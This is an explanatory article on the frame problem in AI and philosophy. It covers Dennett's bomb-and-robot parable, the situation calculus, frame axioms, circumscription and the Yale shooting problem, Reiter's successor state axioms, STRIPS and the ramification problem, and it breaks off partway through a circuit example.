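# The frame problem and cognitive wheels: limits on planning in autonomous agents

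## What a planning agent has to work out before it acts

In artificial intelligence and the philosophy of mind, the frame problem is the difficulty an agent faces in working out, before it acts, what the action will change, what it will leave as it was, and which of its many stored facts it needs to consider. The computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named the problem in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969), while trying to describe actions in formal logic. Philosophers later used the name for a broader question about relevance. Both versions apply to autonomous agents, which choose and carry out actions towards a goal without a person approving each step.

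The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), introduced the problem with a story about three robots. The first, R1, has only to look after itself. It learns that its spare battery is in a locked room with a time bomb that will soon go off. R1 finds the room and the key. Because the battery is on a wagon, it chooses an action it calls PULLOUT (Wagon, Room, t), which means pulling the wagon out of the room at time t. This gets the battery out of the room, but the bomb is on the same wagon and comes out too. R1 had the bomb's position in its store of facts but had not inferred that pulling out the wagon would also bring out the bomb.

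The designers decide that their next robot must deduce the side effects of its actions as well as the intended effects. They build R1D1, the robot-deducer, and put it in the same predicament. R1D1 also comes up with PULLOUT and then begins, as designed, to deduce the consequences. The bomb explodes when the robot has just proved that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls and has started to prove that the wheels will turn more times than the wagon has wheels.

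The designers give the third robot, R2D1, a method of tagging each implication as relevant or irrelevant to the task. R2D1 sits outside the room, apparently idle. When they shout at it to do something, it answers that it is busy ignoring thousands of implications it has found irrelevant and adding each new one to the list of things to ignore, and the bomb goes off again.

R1 fails because it misses a consequence, and more facts would not have helped, since it already had the one it needed. R1D1 fails because its deduction has no limit. Everything it proves is true, but almost all of it is useless, and although it would presumably have reached the conclusion about the bomb eventually, it had no way to prioritize it. R2D1 tries to separate relevant implications from irrelevant ones, but it must derive each implication before it can dismiss it. It therefore makes all of R1D1's deductions and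 also has to sort them.

The machines in Dennett's story are hypothetical, and the story depends on the assumption that they reach conclusions one at a time by inference from stored sentences. When Dennett wrote it, this was a serious proposal for building an intelligent machine.

### The parts of a planner

McCarthy and Hayes had described such a machine fifteen years earlier and called it a "reasoning program". It uses sentences in a formal logical language for most of its description of the world, for its goals and subgoals, and for its rules about how the world behaves and what each strategy leads to. The program searches for a strategy that it can prove will achieve the goal and, if it finds one, carries it out. By this standard, the stored information is adequate for a problem only if those sentences logically imply that some strategy will solve it.

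The properties in the description that can change over time, such as where a cup is, are called fluents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* describes a hypothetical tea-making robot whose database holds the location of the cup, the room temperature, the configuration of the robot's arms, the date and the colour of the teapot. An action takes the world from one situation to the next, changing some fluents and leaving the others unchanged. McCarthy and Hayes write result(p, σ, s) for the situation that follows when a person p carries out action σ in situation s. Logicians call this way of describing situations, actions and fluents the situation calculus. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the present situation to one in which the goal holds.

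One of their own examples shows how much such a proof demands. A man called John wants to walk home from his office. His strategy is to face south, walk 17 blocks, turn right, and keep walking until the street sign reads "Chestnut Street". To prove that this gets him home, the program needs:

- the local geography, including the fact that the first street runs at least 17 blocks south
- the effect of each action
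- a principle of mathematical induction, to show that the loop of 17 blocks comes to an end
- the fact that the sign will read "Chestnut Street" when he reaches the right corner
- a separate statement that Chestnut Street is a finite number of blocks away, without which the proof could not exclude John's walking for ever

The name on the street sign is itself a fluent, and John can learn its value only by taking another action, looking at the sign.

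McCarthy and Hayes divided intelligence into two parts. The epistemological part represents the world in a form from which solutions follow, and the heuristic part finds the solution and decides what to do. Their paper deals only with representation. To set aside the search for plans, they imagined the Missouri program (its motto is "Show me"), which does not look for plans itself. A person presents the steps of a proof, and the program checks them. If the proof shows that the program should act, it acts.

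This division helps explain why the robots failed. R1D1 does not seem to have represented the world wrongly, since each conclusion it reached was correct. A Missouri program in its place would have rejected the plan in time if an engineer had supplied the short proof about the bomb. R1D1 and R2D1 both lacked a way to find that proof among all the others.

Finally, a planning agent has to work out what to do in the time available. For McCarthy and Hayes, an entity is intelligent if it has an adequate model of the world, is clever enough to answer a wide variety of questions from it, can get further information when it needs to, and can perform the tasks that its goals demand and its body permits. Their definition sets no time limit. In Dennett's view, a creature that could solve anything given a million years would not be intelligent at all, and stored information is useless to an agent that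 cannot reach it in time. He does not insist on speed as a condition of intelligence, though. His argument needs only the fact that people do think quickly, which still has to be explained.

### The midnight snack

Dennett finds the problem in everyday tasks, such as making a sandwich, as well as in dealing with bombs. Late one evening he suspects that there is leftover turkey, mayonnaise and beer in the fridge, and bread in the breadbox. He forms a "childishly simple plan": fetch the ingredients, make a sandwich and pour the beer. He will need a knife, a plate and a glass. He carries out the plan and it works.

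The plan works only because he knows a great deal that it does not mention. Friction and inertia will keep the turkey between the slices and the bread on the plate as he carries it to his chair. Beer poured into the glass is no longer in the bottle. A left hand holding the mayonnaise jar cannot also spread with the knife. Mayonnaise does not dissolve knives on contact, and opening the refrigerator does not cause a nuclear holocaust in the kitchen. Nobody runs through these facts while making a sandwich, and Dennett thinks this is why philosophers, who studied thinking largely by introspection, overlooked them. Programmers had to notice them, because a computer starts with no knowledge of the world and somebody has to supply all of it.

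Dennett argues that people use this information even though they never notice doing so, because he would have acted differently had someone told him that the turkey was poisoned, the beer explosive or the knife too fragile to spread mayonnaise. The Sphex wasp, by contrast, repeats its routine of checking its burrow until it is exhausted. Dennett uses the same reasoning to set a minimum standard for a snack-making robot. It should be surprised by concrete mayonnaise or a beer glass glued to the shelf, and it can be surprised only if it expected something else.

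The argument shows that the information makes a difference somewhere, but not that the agent checks each item. Dennett says the process had "better not" consist of thousands of tests carried out one after another, but he cannot say what it does consist of. The only available model of using information to plan is the slow, conscious deliberation people go through when they wonder how to get a piano upstairs. AI researchers are betting that the unconscious process resembles it. Dennett concedes that if they are wrong, no one yet knows how the unconscious process works.

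Dennett wants an agent's expectations to be "reliable but not foolproof". People who walk through a piano move in advance can still run into an obstacle they could have foreseen. They get by with remembered lore and frequent checks on progress, but even that requires them to recall the right piece of lore at the right moment.

A planning agent has to store what it knows and, harder still, find the relevant part when it needs it. Dennett puts the number of things a person knows in the trillions, and he thinks nobody believes that a mind stores them as a list of separate sentences. Deriving them all from a small set of axioms is no more realistic, because vast numbers of these facts do not entail one another. To show why access is the harder problem, Dennett supposes that R1D1 knows the exact probability of every effect it could detect. It believes with probability 0.7864 that the wagon's wheels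 will make an audible noise, with probability 0.5 that the door will open inwards, with probability 0.999996 that there will be no live elephants in the room, and with probability 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon when the wagon moves. Only the last of these matters, and R1D1 can't tell that from the probabilities alone. Dennett concludes that an agent with encyclopedic knowledge, including knowledge of cliffs and gravity, will still walk over a cliff unless its design lets it find the right knowledge at the right time.

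In *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels*, a set of working notes, McCarthy (1985) thought the encyclopedia metaphor defective because an encyclopedia with only the knowledge would not even walk. It also needs a mechanism that reasons from the knowledge to a conclusion about what to do, and then does it. The correction is fair but hardly weakens Dennett's case, since McCarthy also said that no such reasoning program existed and that building one faced "poorly understood difficulties". He added that even a Missouri program, which could check the argument that the steps Dennett lists would produce a snack, would not be easy to write.

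### Where the names come from

McCarthy and Hayes encountered the frame problem when they tried to prove that one person could start a conversation with another by looking up a number in the telephone book and dialling it. They could not complete the proof without assuming that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. A longer sequence of actions would need many such statements, which researchers later called frame axioms. As one possible solution, McCarthy and Hayes suggested attaching several fluents to a "frame" and describing each action by the fluents it changes, with all the others presumed unchanged.

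The word "frame" has caused some confusion. Raphael (1970), in *The Frame Problem in Problem-Solving Systems*, explained the frame problem as the difficulty of maintaining a suitable "frame of reference" at each stage of solving a problem. The AI researcher Marvin Minsky then used "frames" to mean stereotyped descriptions of familiar situations. McCarthy (1981), in *Comments on Brainstorms*, reported that few people saw much connection between Minsky's frames and the frame problem. McCarthy (1987) wondered whether "persistence problem" would have been a better name.

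The term "frame problem" entered philosophy through Dennett's *Brainstorms* (1978), which calls it "an abstract epistemological problem" that AI had in effect discovered. When a creature with many beliefs acts, the world changes and many of its beliefs need revising. It cannot rely on perception alone to revise them, because many of the changes it knows about happen where it cannot perceive them, so it must have some internal way of keeping its beliefs up to date. Dennett thought that if reasoning were deduction from a set of propositions, as philosophers had traditionally supposed, there would be too many combinations to work through. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised much the same question from a roboticist's point of view in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), asking how the machine's program determines which beliefs to re-evaluate once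 the robot has begun a course of action.

The term "frame problem" thus covers two problems. The narrow one, the logical frame problem, is how to state in logic what actions change without also listing everything they leave unchanged. McCarthy (1980), in *The Frame Problem in the 1980s*, described it as expressing common-sense knowledge of "what remains constant when changes occur". The broad one, the relevance problem, is how an agent uses what matters without examining everything that does not. Solving the logical problem could give R1D1 a compact description of what PULLOUT leaves unchanged, but R1D1 might still think about the wheels before the bomb.

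*Cognitive Wheels* treats the wide problem, which Dennett calls "the whole pudding", a phrase he borrows from Hayes. He apologises to McCarthy and Hayes for joining those who had taken over their term, but argues that solutions to the narrow problem may only move the difficulty elsewhere, in which case the name should go to that elusive difficulty. In his 1985 notes, McCarthy instead proposes keeping "frame problem" for the narrow version and finding a more descriptive name for the generalisation, perhaps "prediction problem", which he took from the AI researcher Drew McDermott. Philosophers continued to use "frame problem" for the wide problem.

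The essay also introduced the term "cognitive wheel" for a proposed cognitive design that is profoundly unlike anything biological, however well it works. Dennett wanted the term because he suspected that every proposal at the time for handling the frame problem would not explain how a person makes a sandwich, even if it one day guided a robot successfully.

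## The logical frame problem and its solutions

Suppose a red object is in the house, and an agent paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. Anyone can tell that the object ends up blue and in the garden, but a program using classical logic cannot prove this from a description of what painting and moving change. This example, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates the logical frame problem.

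### Painting and moving an object

In the situation calculus, Holds(f, s) means that the fluent f holds in situation s. With a single agent there is no need to name who acts, so McCarthy and Hayes's result(p, σ, s) shortens to Result(a, s), where a is the action. Two formulae describe the effects of the actions, for any object x, colour c, position p and situation s:

- Holds(Colour(x, c), Result(Paint(x, c), s))
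- Holds(Position(x, p), Result(Move(x, p), s))

An object has colour c once the agent has painted it that colour (the colour formula) and is at position p once the agent has moved it there (the position formula).

Painting A blue in the starting situation, S0, leads to S1, and moving A to the garden then leads to S2. The colour formula implies that A is blue in S1, and the position formula implies that A is in the garden in S2. Neither formula implies anything about A's colour in S2, because the colour formula covers only situations that result from painting, and S2 results from moving.

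A conclusion follows in classical logic only if it is true in every model of the premises, which means, roughly, in every imaginable world where all the premises are true. A stays blue in some of these worlds, but in others moving it turns it green. Such a world is strange, but it violates neither formula, so the formulae don't prove that A stays blue. They also don't rule out a world where painting A, one step earlier, moves it from the house to the roof.

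*The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* (Gryz, 2013) shows the same failure halfway through a plan. Block B sits on block A, while C and D stand on their own. A robot must get A onto C and D onto A, so it should take B off A, put A on C, and put D on A. Before it can put A on C, it has to prove that nothing is on C. Nothing was there at the start, and taking B off A doesn't affect C. But neither the description of the starting situation nor the effects of the actions imply that C is still clear, so the proof stops at its fourth line.

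### Frame axioms and their number

The obvious repair is to write down what each action leaves alone. For the painted object, this takes two frame axioms (the arrow means "if … then"):

- Holds(Colour(x, c), s) → Holds(Colour(x, c), Result(Move(x, p), s))
- Holds(Position(x, p), s) → Holds(Position(x, p), Result(Paint(x, c), s))

Moving an object does not change its colour, and painting it does not change its position. Since A is blue in S1, we can now prove that it is blue in S2.

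Two extra formulae are manageable, but the number of frame axioms grows with the product of actions and fluents. An agent with 20 actions in a world with 50 fluents has 1,000 action-fluent pairs. If each action changes two fluents, 40 of those pairs are effects, and each of the other 960 needs a frame axiom. Under the same assumption, an agent with 200 actions and 500 fluents would need 99,600 frame axioms.

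The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* (2003) accepts that writing out all these axioms solves the purely logical problem, and notes that researchers have done so successfully in quite complex domains. But Gryz points out that a system that has to look through so many axioms will slow down dramatically. The axioms are also tedious to maintain. Adding a 21st action that changes two fluents requires 48 new frame axioms, and the designer can easily forget one.

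Frame axioms can also become false when the setting changes. If the blocks are arranged so that taking B off A makes D fall onto C, the axiom that C stays clear is wrong. Gryz adds that people do not reason with frame axioms, since nobody who picks up a block reminds themselves that its neighbour is still the same distance from the Sun. That objection matters more for a theory of human thought than for building a robot that works.

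### A rule with open-ended exceptions

One English sentence could replace all 960 axioms: a fluent keeps its value unless the agent knows of something that changes it. This is the law of inertia, and the word "unless" makes it hard to express in logic.

Classical logic is monotonic, meaning that if a set of premises T implies a conclusion B, then T together with any further premise still implies B. Mathematicians need this property because a theorem should still hold when somebody learns something new, but it does not suit rules of thumb, which have exceptions. Suppose a programmer writes that moving an object never changes its colour, and later realises that the agent might move an object into a pot of paint. If the programmer adds this fact, the old conclusion still follows, so the program can prove both that the object has kept its colour and that it has not. In classical logic, a contradiction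 like this implies every statement.

The programmer could instead write the exception into the rule, so that moving preserves colour unless the destination is a pot of paint. But then the program has to prove that the garden is not a pot of paint before it can conclude anything about A's colour. The programmer also has to think of every other exception in advance.

People planning a trip to the airport ignore earthquakes and meteor strikes, but change the plan if they hear of one. This kind of reasoning is non-monotonic, because a reasoner who learns a new premise may have to withdraw an earlier conclusion. Three papers in 1980 proposed logics for it: McCarthy's circumscription, Raymond Reiter's default logic, and Drew McDermott and Jon Doyle's logic with an operator for what is provable.

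McCarthy (1986), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, applied circumscription to the frame problem by minimising abnormality. The method uses a predicate, Ab, for whatever is abnormal. With its help, the law of inertia becomes one axiom (¬ means "not" and ↔ means "if and only if"):

¬Ab(f, a, s) → [Holds(f, s) ↔ Holds(f, Result(a, s))]

Unless the fluent f is abnormal with respect to action a in situation s, it holds after the action exactly when it held before. On its own the axiom is useless, because the program cannot prove that anything is normal. Circumscription fills the gap by discarding every model that contains more abnormality than the axioms require. The program then accepts whatever is true in all the models that remain, which are the minimal models. In its simplest form the definition is:

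CIRC[Φ; Ab] = Φ ∧ ¬∃q [Φ(q) ∧ q < Ab]

Here Φ stands for all the axioms, ∧ means "and", and ∃q means "there is a predicate q". Φ(q) is the same axioms with q in place of Ab, and q < Ab means that q covers only cases that Ab covers, but not all of them. The formula therefore means that the axioms are true and that no smaller set of abnormalities would satisfy them. For the frame problem, McCarthy also let the facts about which fluents hold vary from one model to another.

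The logician Vladimir Lifschitz points out in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default* that "smaller" refers to inclusion, not number. One set of abnormalities is smaller than another only if it is a proper subset of the other. If each set contains something the other lacks, neither is smaller.

The method works for A's colour. Painting A blue has to change its colour, so colour is abnormal at that step. No axiom requires the colour to change when A moves, so in every minimal model A is still blue in the garden. If the programmer later adds the fact about the pot of paint, colour becomes abnormal for that move. The earlier conclusion then no longer follows, and no contradiction arises.

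### The Yale shooting problem

McCarthy used this approach to describe a world of blocks that an agent can move and paint. He hoped that the right facts would stay unchanged in all the minimal models, but they did not. In *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem* (1986), Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott of Yale used a much simpler story to show what goes wrong. They observed that researchers had studied the technical properties of these logics in detail but mostly had not tested whether the logics gave the expected results on practical problems.

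The story has a gun, a victim named Fred (a turkey in many versions) and two fluents, Loaded and Alive. Loading makes Loaded true, waiting has no effects, and shooting makes Alive false if the gun is loaded. At the start Fred is alive and the gun is unloaded. The agent loads the gun, waits and shoots.

Fred dies in one minimal model, as expected, but in another the gun becomes unloaded during the wait and he survives. For simplicity, the table below assumes that the gun stays loaded after firing.

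| Situation | Loaded (expected) | Alive (expected) | Loaded (unwanted) | Alive (unwanted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0, at the start | no | yes | no | yes |
| s1, after loading | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| s2, after waiting | yes | yes | no | yes |
| s3, after shooting | yes | no | no | yes |

The expected model and the unwanted model each contain two abnormalities. In both, Loaded changes during loading, because an axiom requires it. The second abnormality is that Alive changes during shooting in the expected model, while Loaded changes again during waiting in the unwanted one.

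Neither model can avoid its other abnormality without adding a new one. In the expected model, Fred can survive only if the gun becomes unloaded beforehand, which adds an abnormality during the wait. In the unwanted model, the gun can stay loaded only if Fred dies, which adds an abnormality during the shooting. Each set of abnormalities contains something the other lacks, so both models are minimal. Counting abnormalities would not help either, since each model has two.

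The program accepts only what is true in all the minimal models. It can conclude that either Fred is dead or the gun came unloaded during the wait, but it cannot conclude that Fred is dead. A planner built on this logic could not verify a sound plan for shooting a turkey. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it would fail in the same way in all but the simplest planning problems.

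The unwanted model looks absurd because nothing happens during the wait that could unload a gun. But circumscription compares sets of changes and treats caused and uncaused changes alike.

The example of the painted object has the same flaw, though it is less obvious. In one minimal model, A jumps to the garden while the agent is painting it, so the later move changes nothing. The intended model does not rule this one out, because neither model's set of changes includes the other's. A still ends up blue and in the garden, so the program gets the final state right, but it cannot prove that A stayed in the house while the agent painted it.

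Hanks and McDermott concluded from their example that the problem did not depend on the choice of logic or the representation of time, and that the non-monotonic logics they had considered were "inherently incapable" of this kind of default reasoning.

Lifschitz thinks Hanks and McDermott had shown less than that. Reiter's default logic contains a rule, the frame default, that expresses inertia directly. It lets us conclude that a fluent holds after an action if it held before and if it is consistent to assume that it still does. Hanks and McDermott instead kept the abnormality axioms and added a default that things are normal, so they did not test this rule.

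The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, however, derives the unwanted outcome from a default rule of inertia as well. The disagreement is probably due to how one writes the effect of shooting. The encyclopedia writes it as an implication that if the gun is loaded, Fred is dead after the shot. It follows that if Fred is alive after the shot, the gun was not loaded. A program can therefore apply inertia to Fred first, conclude that he survives, and infer that the gun became unloaded.

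Lifschitz describes a later practice, taken from logic programming, of writing effects as one-way rules of inference. With such a rule, a program can infer Fred's death from the loaded gun, but it can't infer from his survival that the gun was unloaded. No other rule supports the conclusion that the gun became unloaded, so the program infers that Fred dies.

Researchers proposed many other repairs. Some minimised only changes that have no cause. *The Event Calculus Explained*, by Shanahan, presents a repair that is easy to follow. The event calculus is a relative of the situation calculus that uses points in time instead of situations. A fluent holds at a given time if some earlier event started it and nothing has ended it since. One part of the theory lists which events start or end which fluents, and another lists which events happen and when. Shanahan circumscribes the two parts separately.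 No axiom in the list of effects makes waiting unload a gun, so minimising that list on its own rules out this effect. Fred would live if waiting did unload guns, but this doesn't affect the result because what happens to Fred is not part of that list.

### Reiter's successor state axioms

Other researchers doubted that the frame problem needed a new logic. Andrew Haas suggested in 1987 that the axioms should state which actions could explain a given change, instead of what each action leaves unchanged. Lenhart Schubert's *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem* (1990) gives an example: if a robot holds an object in one situation and no longer holds it in the next, then the action in between was putting it down. The robot therefore still holds the object after any other action, so one axiom covers painting, moving, opening doors and everything else the robot can do.

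Reiter (1991) built this idea into a standard form, the successor state axiom. There is one for each fluent F (∨ means "or"):

Holds(F, Result(a, s)) ↔ γ⁺(a, s) ∨ [Holds(F, s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(a, s)]

The parts have the following meanings:

- Holds(F, Result(a, s)): the fluent F holds after action a.
- γ⁺(a, s): the conditions under which a, carried out in s, makes F true.
- Holds(F, s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(a, s): F held already, and the action did not make it false.
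- ↔: F holds after the action in these cases and in no others.

A fluent holds after an action if the action made it true, or if it held before and the action did not make it false.

To write a successor state axiom, the designer lists everything that can change the fluent. Brachman and Levesque (2005) use the fluent Broken. A robot breaks a fragile object by dropping it, and a bomb breaks an object by exploding next to it. Repairing the object makes Broken false. The axiom combines these facts. An object is broken after an action if and only if the action dropped it and it was fragile, or the action exploded a bomb next to it, or it was already broken and the action did not repair it.

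For the colour of an object, the axiom is:

Holds(Colour(x, c), Result(a, s)) ↔ a = Paint(x, c) ∨ [Holds(Colour(x, c), s) ∧ ¬∃d (d ≠ c ∧ a = Paint(x, d))]

An object has colour c after an action if the action was painting it c, or if it had colour c already and the action was not painting it some other colour d. The proof about A now goes through:

1. The action that leads to S1 is Paint(A, Blue), so A is blue in S1.
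2. A is no longer red in S1, because the agent has just painted it a colour other than red.
3. The action that leads to S2 is Move(A, Garden), which is not a way of painting anything. A therefore has the same colour in S2 as it had in S1, and is blue.

A similar axiom for position implies that A is still in the house in S1 and is in the garden in S2. The only additional premises are that Paint and Move are different actions, and that the colours and places differ from one another. Logicians have a short notation for saying that all the names in a list refer to different things.

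This is ordinary classical logic, with nothing to minimise, and the Yale shooting problem does not arise. The gun is loaded after an action if the action was loading it, or if it was loaded before and the action did not unload it. Waiting does not unload the gun, so it is still loaded when the agent shoots, and Fred dies in every model.

Each fluent has one successor state axiom, so an agent with 20 actions and 50 fluents needs 50 of them. These replace both the 960 frame axioms and the separate formulae for the 40 effects. The axioms are also short. With 40 effects spread over 50 fluents, the average axiom mentions fewer than one action. To add an action that changes two fluents, the designer amends two axioms instead of writing 48 new frame axioms.

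In return, the designer must assume that the list of causes is complete. The "only if" half of the axiom means that nothing else can change the fluent. If the designer has overlooked that sunlight can bleach A or that another robot can spray it, the program will prove that A is still blue, with no sign of error in the proof. Indirect effects and unlisted preconditions make the assumption even harder to satisfy.

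The designer also cannot fix an omission by adding a sentence. A new formula saying that moving an object into a pot of green paint turns it green would contradict the axiom for colour, so somebody has to edit that axiom to include the new cause. Circumscription was supposed to let a program withdraw a conclusion when it learned of an exception, but with Reiter's method the person who maintains the axioms has to do this. The method is reasonable for a factory robot with a fixed repertoire, but poorly suited to a machine that has to learn about new causes of change by itself.

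The axioms also inherit the limits of the basic situation calculus. According to Brachman and Levesque, it cannot describe simultaneous actions, continuous actions such as pushing an object from one place to another, or actions made up of other actions. It can express what would happen if the agent did something, but not that the agent has done it.

Finally, a compact description can still require a long calculation. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, distinguishes the representational frame problem, which successor state axioms solve, from the inferential frame problem, which they do not solve. Suppose the agent with 50 fluents wants to know the complete state of the world after a ten-step plan. It has to apply 50 axioms at each step, for a total of 500 applications. Of these, 20 record a change and 480 confirm that a fluent has kept its value.

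A program that needs to know about only one fluent can avoid most of this by working backwards, which logicians call regression. To find out whether A is blue in S2, it checks whether A was blue in S1, and finds that the agent had just painted it blue. It can ignore the other 49 fluents. An agent that must keep its whole picture of the world up to date can't use this shortcut.

### Listing only the changes

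Engineers avoided those 480 steps long before logicians settled the representational problem. In 1971 Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson, of the Stanford Research Institute, published STRIPS, a planner for the institute's mobile robot Shakey. STRIPS stores its description of the world as a collection of formulae. Each action has a set of preconditions, a list of formulae to delete and a list to add. To work out the result of an action, the planner makes the deletions and additions and copies everything else into the new description.

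For the painted object, the description starts as Colour(A, Red) and Position(A, House). Painting A blue deletes Colour(A, Red) and adds Colour(A, Blue), and the planner copies Position(A, House) into the new description. Moving A to the garden deletes Position(A, House) and adds Position(A, Garden), and the planner copies Colour(A, Blue). The final description is correct without any frame axioms.

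STRIPS builds the law of inertia into the way it copies facts from one description to the next, rather than stating it as a formula. The planner still uses logic to work out whether a goal follows from a given description, but not to carry facts forward. This approach is close to the "frame" that McCarthy and Hayes suggested in 1969.

This method is a solution if the goal is to get a robot across a room. But the only justification it provides for the agent's belief that A is still blue is that the program did not change that formula. It also depends on the same assumption as Reiter's axioms, that the lists of changes are complete.

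McDermott (1987) called the general strategy behind this the "sleeping dog" strategy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he was concerned with the computational aspect of the frame problem, which is how to compute the consequences of an action without going through everything the action does not affect. Under his strategy, a program changes only the parts of its stored description that represent what has changed and leaves the rest alone. The description can be any data structure, not just a collection of formulae as in STRIPS, and the program can alter it in place. The work of updating it after an action is then roughly proportional to the number of changes. If an action changes two fluents, the program makes two alterations, whether it stores 50 facts or 50 million.

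Most symbolic AI programs use some version of the sleeping dog strategy. With it, Dennett's R1D1 would not have needed to prove that pulling out the wagon leaves the walls the same colour, because the program would have assumed this by default. But unless the description of PULLOUT mentioned whatever else was on the wagon, the program would also have assumed that the bomb stayed where it was, repeating R1's mistake.

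### How far the problem is solved

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, "the dust has settled" and the frame problem in its technical form is more or less solved. It cites Shanahan (1997) and Lifschitz (2015). Lifschitz's article follows one solution, Reiter's frame default, from its publication to its use in engineering, and he calls this history only a small part of the research on the frame problem.

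In 1987 the frame default's prospects looked poor. Nobody had used it to describe a particular domain, no known software could reason with it, and the Yale shooting problem had discredited the closely related idea of minimising change. That same year, though, researchers noticed that the programming language Prolog already contained something very similar. Prolog treats a statement as false if it tries and fails to prove it, so programmers can write rules that apply unless there is evidence to the contrary.

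Lifschitz illustrates this with a room that Bob enters while Alice is already inside. A short Prolog program needs one rule for entering and two for inertia. Under the inertia rules, people stay where they were, inside or outside, unless the program can prove otherwise. A query for who is in the room afterwards returns Bob and Alice.

Faster programs for this kind of reasoning, called answer set solvers, followed. By 2001 a version of the frame default was part of the RCS Advisor, a program for the Space Shuttle. The program checked whether the Reaction Control System (RCS) could still manoeuvre the shuttle in space after several of the system's parts had failed. One of its rules applies the law of inertia to wiring, so the signal on a wire keeps its value unless the program can derive that it has changed. Its programmers preferred the frame default to axioms like those Haas and Schubert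 had proposed because those axioms do not easily handle the many indirect effects of flipping a switch in such a system.

Gryz considers none of the responses to the Yale shooting problem fully successful, and he quotes Leora Morgenstern's 1996 judgement that the proposed solutions to the frame problem "have all failed in at least one respect". He illustrates the difficulty with Hermann, who speaks Pennsylvania Dutch, a form of German. People who speak Pennsylvania Dutch are usually born in Pennsylvania, but people who speak German are usually born outside the United States. By common sense, the rule about Pennsylvania Dutch carries more weight, so Hermann was probably born in Pennsylvania. In default logic, both conclusions about his birthplace are equally acceptable. Gryz thinks that choosing between them takes a sense of relevance, which logic cannot easily capture.

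This is a good objection to default logic as a general theory of common sense, but it is weaker against the treatment of actions, where the conflict is nearly always between inertia and a known effect, and the effect should win. Morgenstern's judgement also predates Shanahan's book and the shuttle program.

The dissenters have a stronger case on problems beyond those McCarthy and Hayes described in 1969. Concurrent actions, chance and continuous change all took more work, and Shanahan's event calculus handles each of them only with additions to the basic calculus.

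Concurrent actions can cancel or reinforce each other. Lifting only the left or only the right side of a full soup bowl spills the soup, but lifting both sides at once raises the bowl without spilling any. A program that added up the effects of the two lifts would wrongly predict a spill. Shanahan introduces a predicate for actions that cancel each other's effects, and a way to give a combination of actions an effect that neither has alone.

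Chance causes trouble for any method that minimises change. Reiter's example is a coin thrown onto a chessboard, which may land on a white square, on a black square, or across both. Before the throw the coin touches neither, so touching both is a bigger change than touching one, and a naive method rules out the coin landing across both. Shanahan adds two fluents that are exempt from inertia and serve only to determine the outcome of the throw. At least one must be true, and both may be. Once the coin has landed, inertia applies again and the coin stays where it is.

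Inertia is the wrong default for continuous change. While a tap fills a vessel, the water level keeps rising even though nobody does anything. In Shanahan's treatment, turning on the tap starts a fluent, Filling, which persists, and the water level follows from how long Filling has held. When the level reaches the rim, it triggers an overflow event, which no agent carries out, and the water begins to spill.

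All these methods start from a list of fluents that somebody has chosen. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on logic-based AI describes the list as typically a fairly small, finite set of features that the designer considers important, picked much as a statistician picks variables for a model. The entry's author knows of no systematic account in the AI literature of how to choose these features.

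## Side effects and unstated preconditions

STRIPS predicts the painted object's colour and position correctly because its lists of changes are complete. Such lists are hard to write for everyday actions because, as Dennett puts it, borrowing from the ecologist Garrett Hardin, you don't do just one thing. Dennett's example is making a midnight snack. His plan includes carrying the plate to the table but doesn't specify that the turkey on it moves too. A planner that changes only what the plan specifies will predict that the turkey stays in the kitchen.

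R1 made the same mistake with the bomb. The battery and the bomb move only because the wagon does. Logicians call such indirect effects ramifications, and working them out is the ramification problem.

### Why general rules need causes

One remedy is to write the missing effect into the action, so that bringing a plate also brings the turkey. The planner would then predict that the turkey moves even when the plate is empty. As Dennett notes, changing the definition of "bring" or "plate" fixes one problem but creates others.

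The number of patches can also grow exponentially. Thielscher (1997), in *Ramification and Causality*, describes a switch shared by n circuits, each with a second switch and a lamp of its own. Closing the shared switch lights a lamp only if the second switch in that lamp's circuit is also closed. A designer who writes every effect into the action therefore needs a separate law for each of the 2ⁿ⁺¹ combinations of switch positions, or 2,048 laws for ten circuits. In the worst case, the designer must rewrite them all after adding one connection to the wiring.

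Indirect effects can also cause further effects. In another of Thielscher's examples, someone flips a switch and the light goes out. A person in the dark room runs into a chair, the chair falls into a television set, and the set implodes and triggers the fire alarm. Thielscher suggests, as an informal guide, that the effects of a single action end where somebody could intervene, such as by catching the chair.

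A general rule avoids the patches: whatever rests on an object is wherever that object is. In the situation calculus, for any objects x and y, position p and situation s:

- Holds(On(x, y), s) ∧ Holds(Position(y, p), s) → Holds(Position(x, p), s)

A planner can use the rule that when an object moves, anything resting on it moves too. If the turkey is on the bread and the bread is on the plate, the planner can apply the rule twice to infer that carrying the plate to the table also brings the turkey there. By the same rule, pulling the wagon out also brings out the bomb on it. Without this rule, a successor state axiom for the turkey's position would have to cover every way of moving anything underneath the turkey.

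The rule has to override the law of inertia, which would otherwise keep the turkey in the kitchen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a suitcase that is open exactly when both its locks are open. If the left lock is open and an agent opens the right one, the suitcase opens, although the agent has no separate action for opening it. Using inertia alone, the program would conclude that the suitcase stays shut.

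But the rule doesn't determine which fluent should change. Once the plate is at the table, the program can satisfy the rule by concluding either that the turkey is there too or that it stayed in the kitchen and is no longer on the plate. Each conclusion adds one change, so a method that minimizes the set of changes allows both, just as it allowed the gun to become unloaded on its own in the Yale shooting problem.

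Thielscher shows the same fault in a simple circuit, where a lamp is on exactly when two switches are both closed. Switch 1 starts open and switch 2 closed, so the lamp is off. When an agent closes switch 1, the lamp should come on, but the rule would also hold if the lamp stayed off and switch 2 sprang open. The rule implies that if switch 1 is closed and the lamp is off, switch 2 must be open. Someone who can see the lamp but not switch 2 can soundly infer the switch's position this way, but the implication is misleading as a prediction of what closing switch 1 will do.

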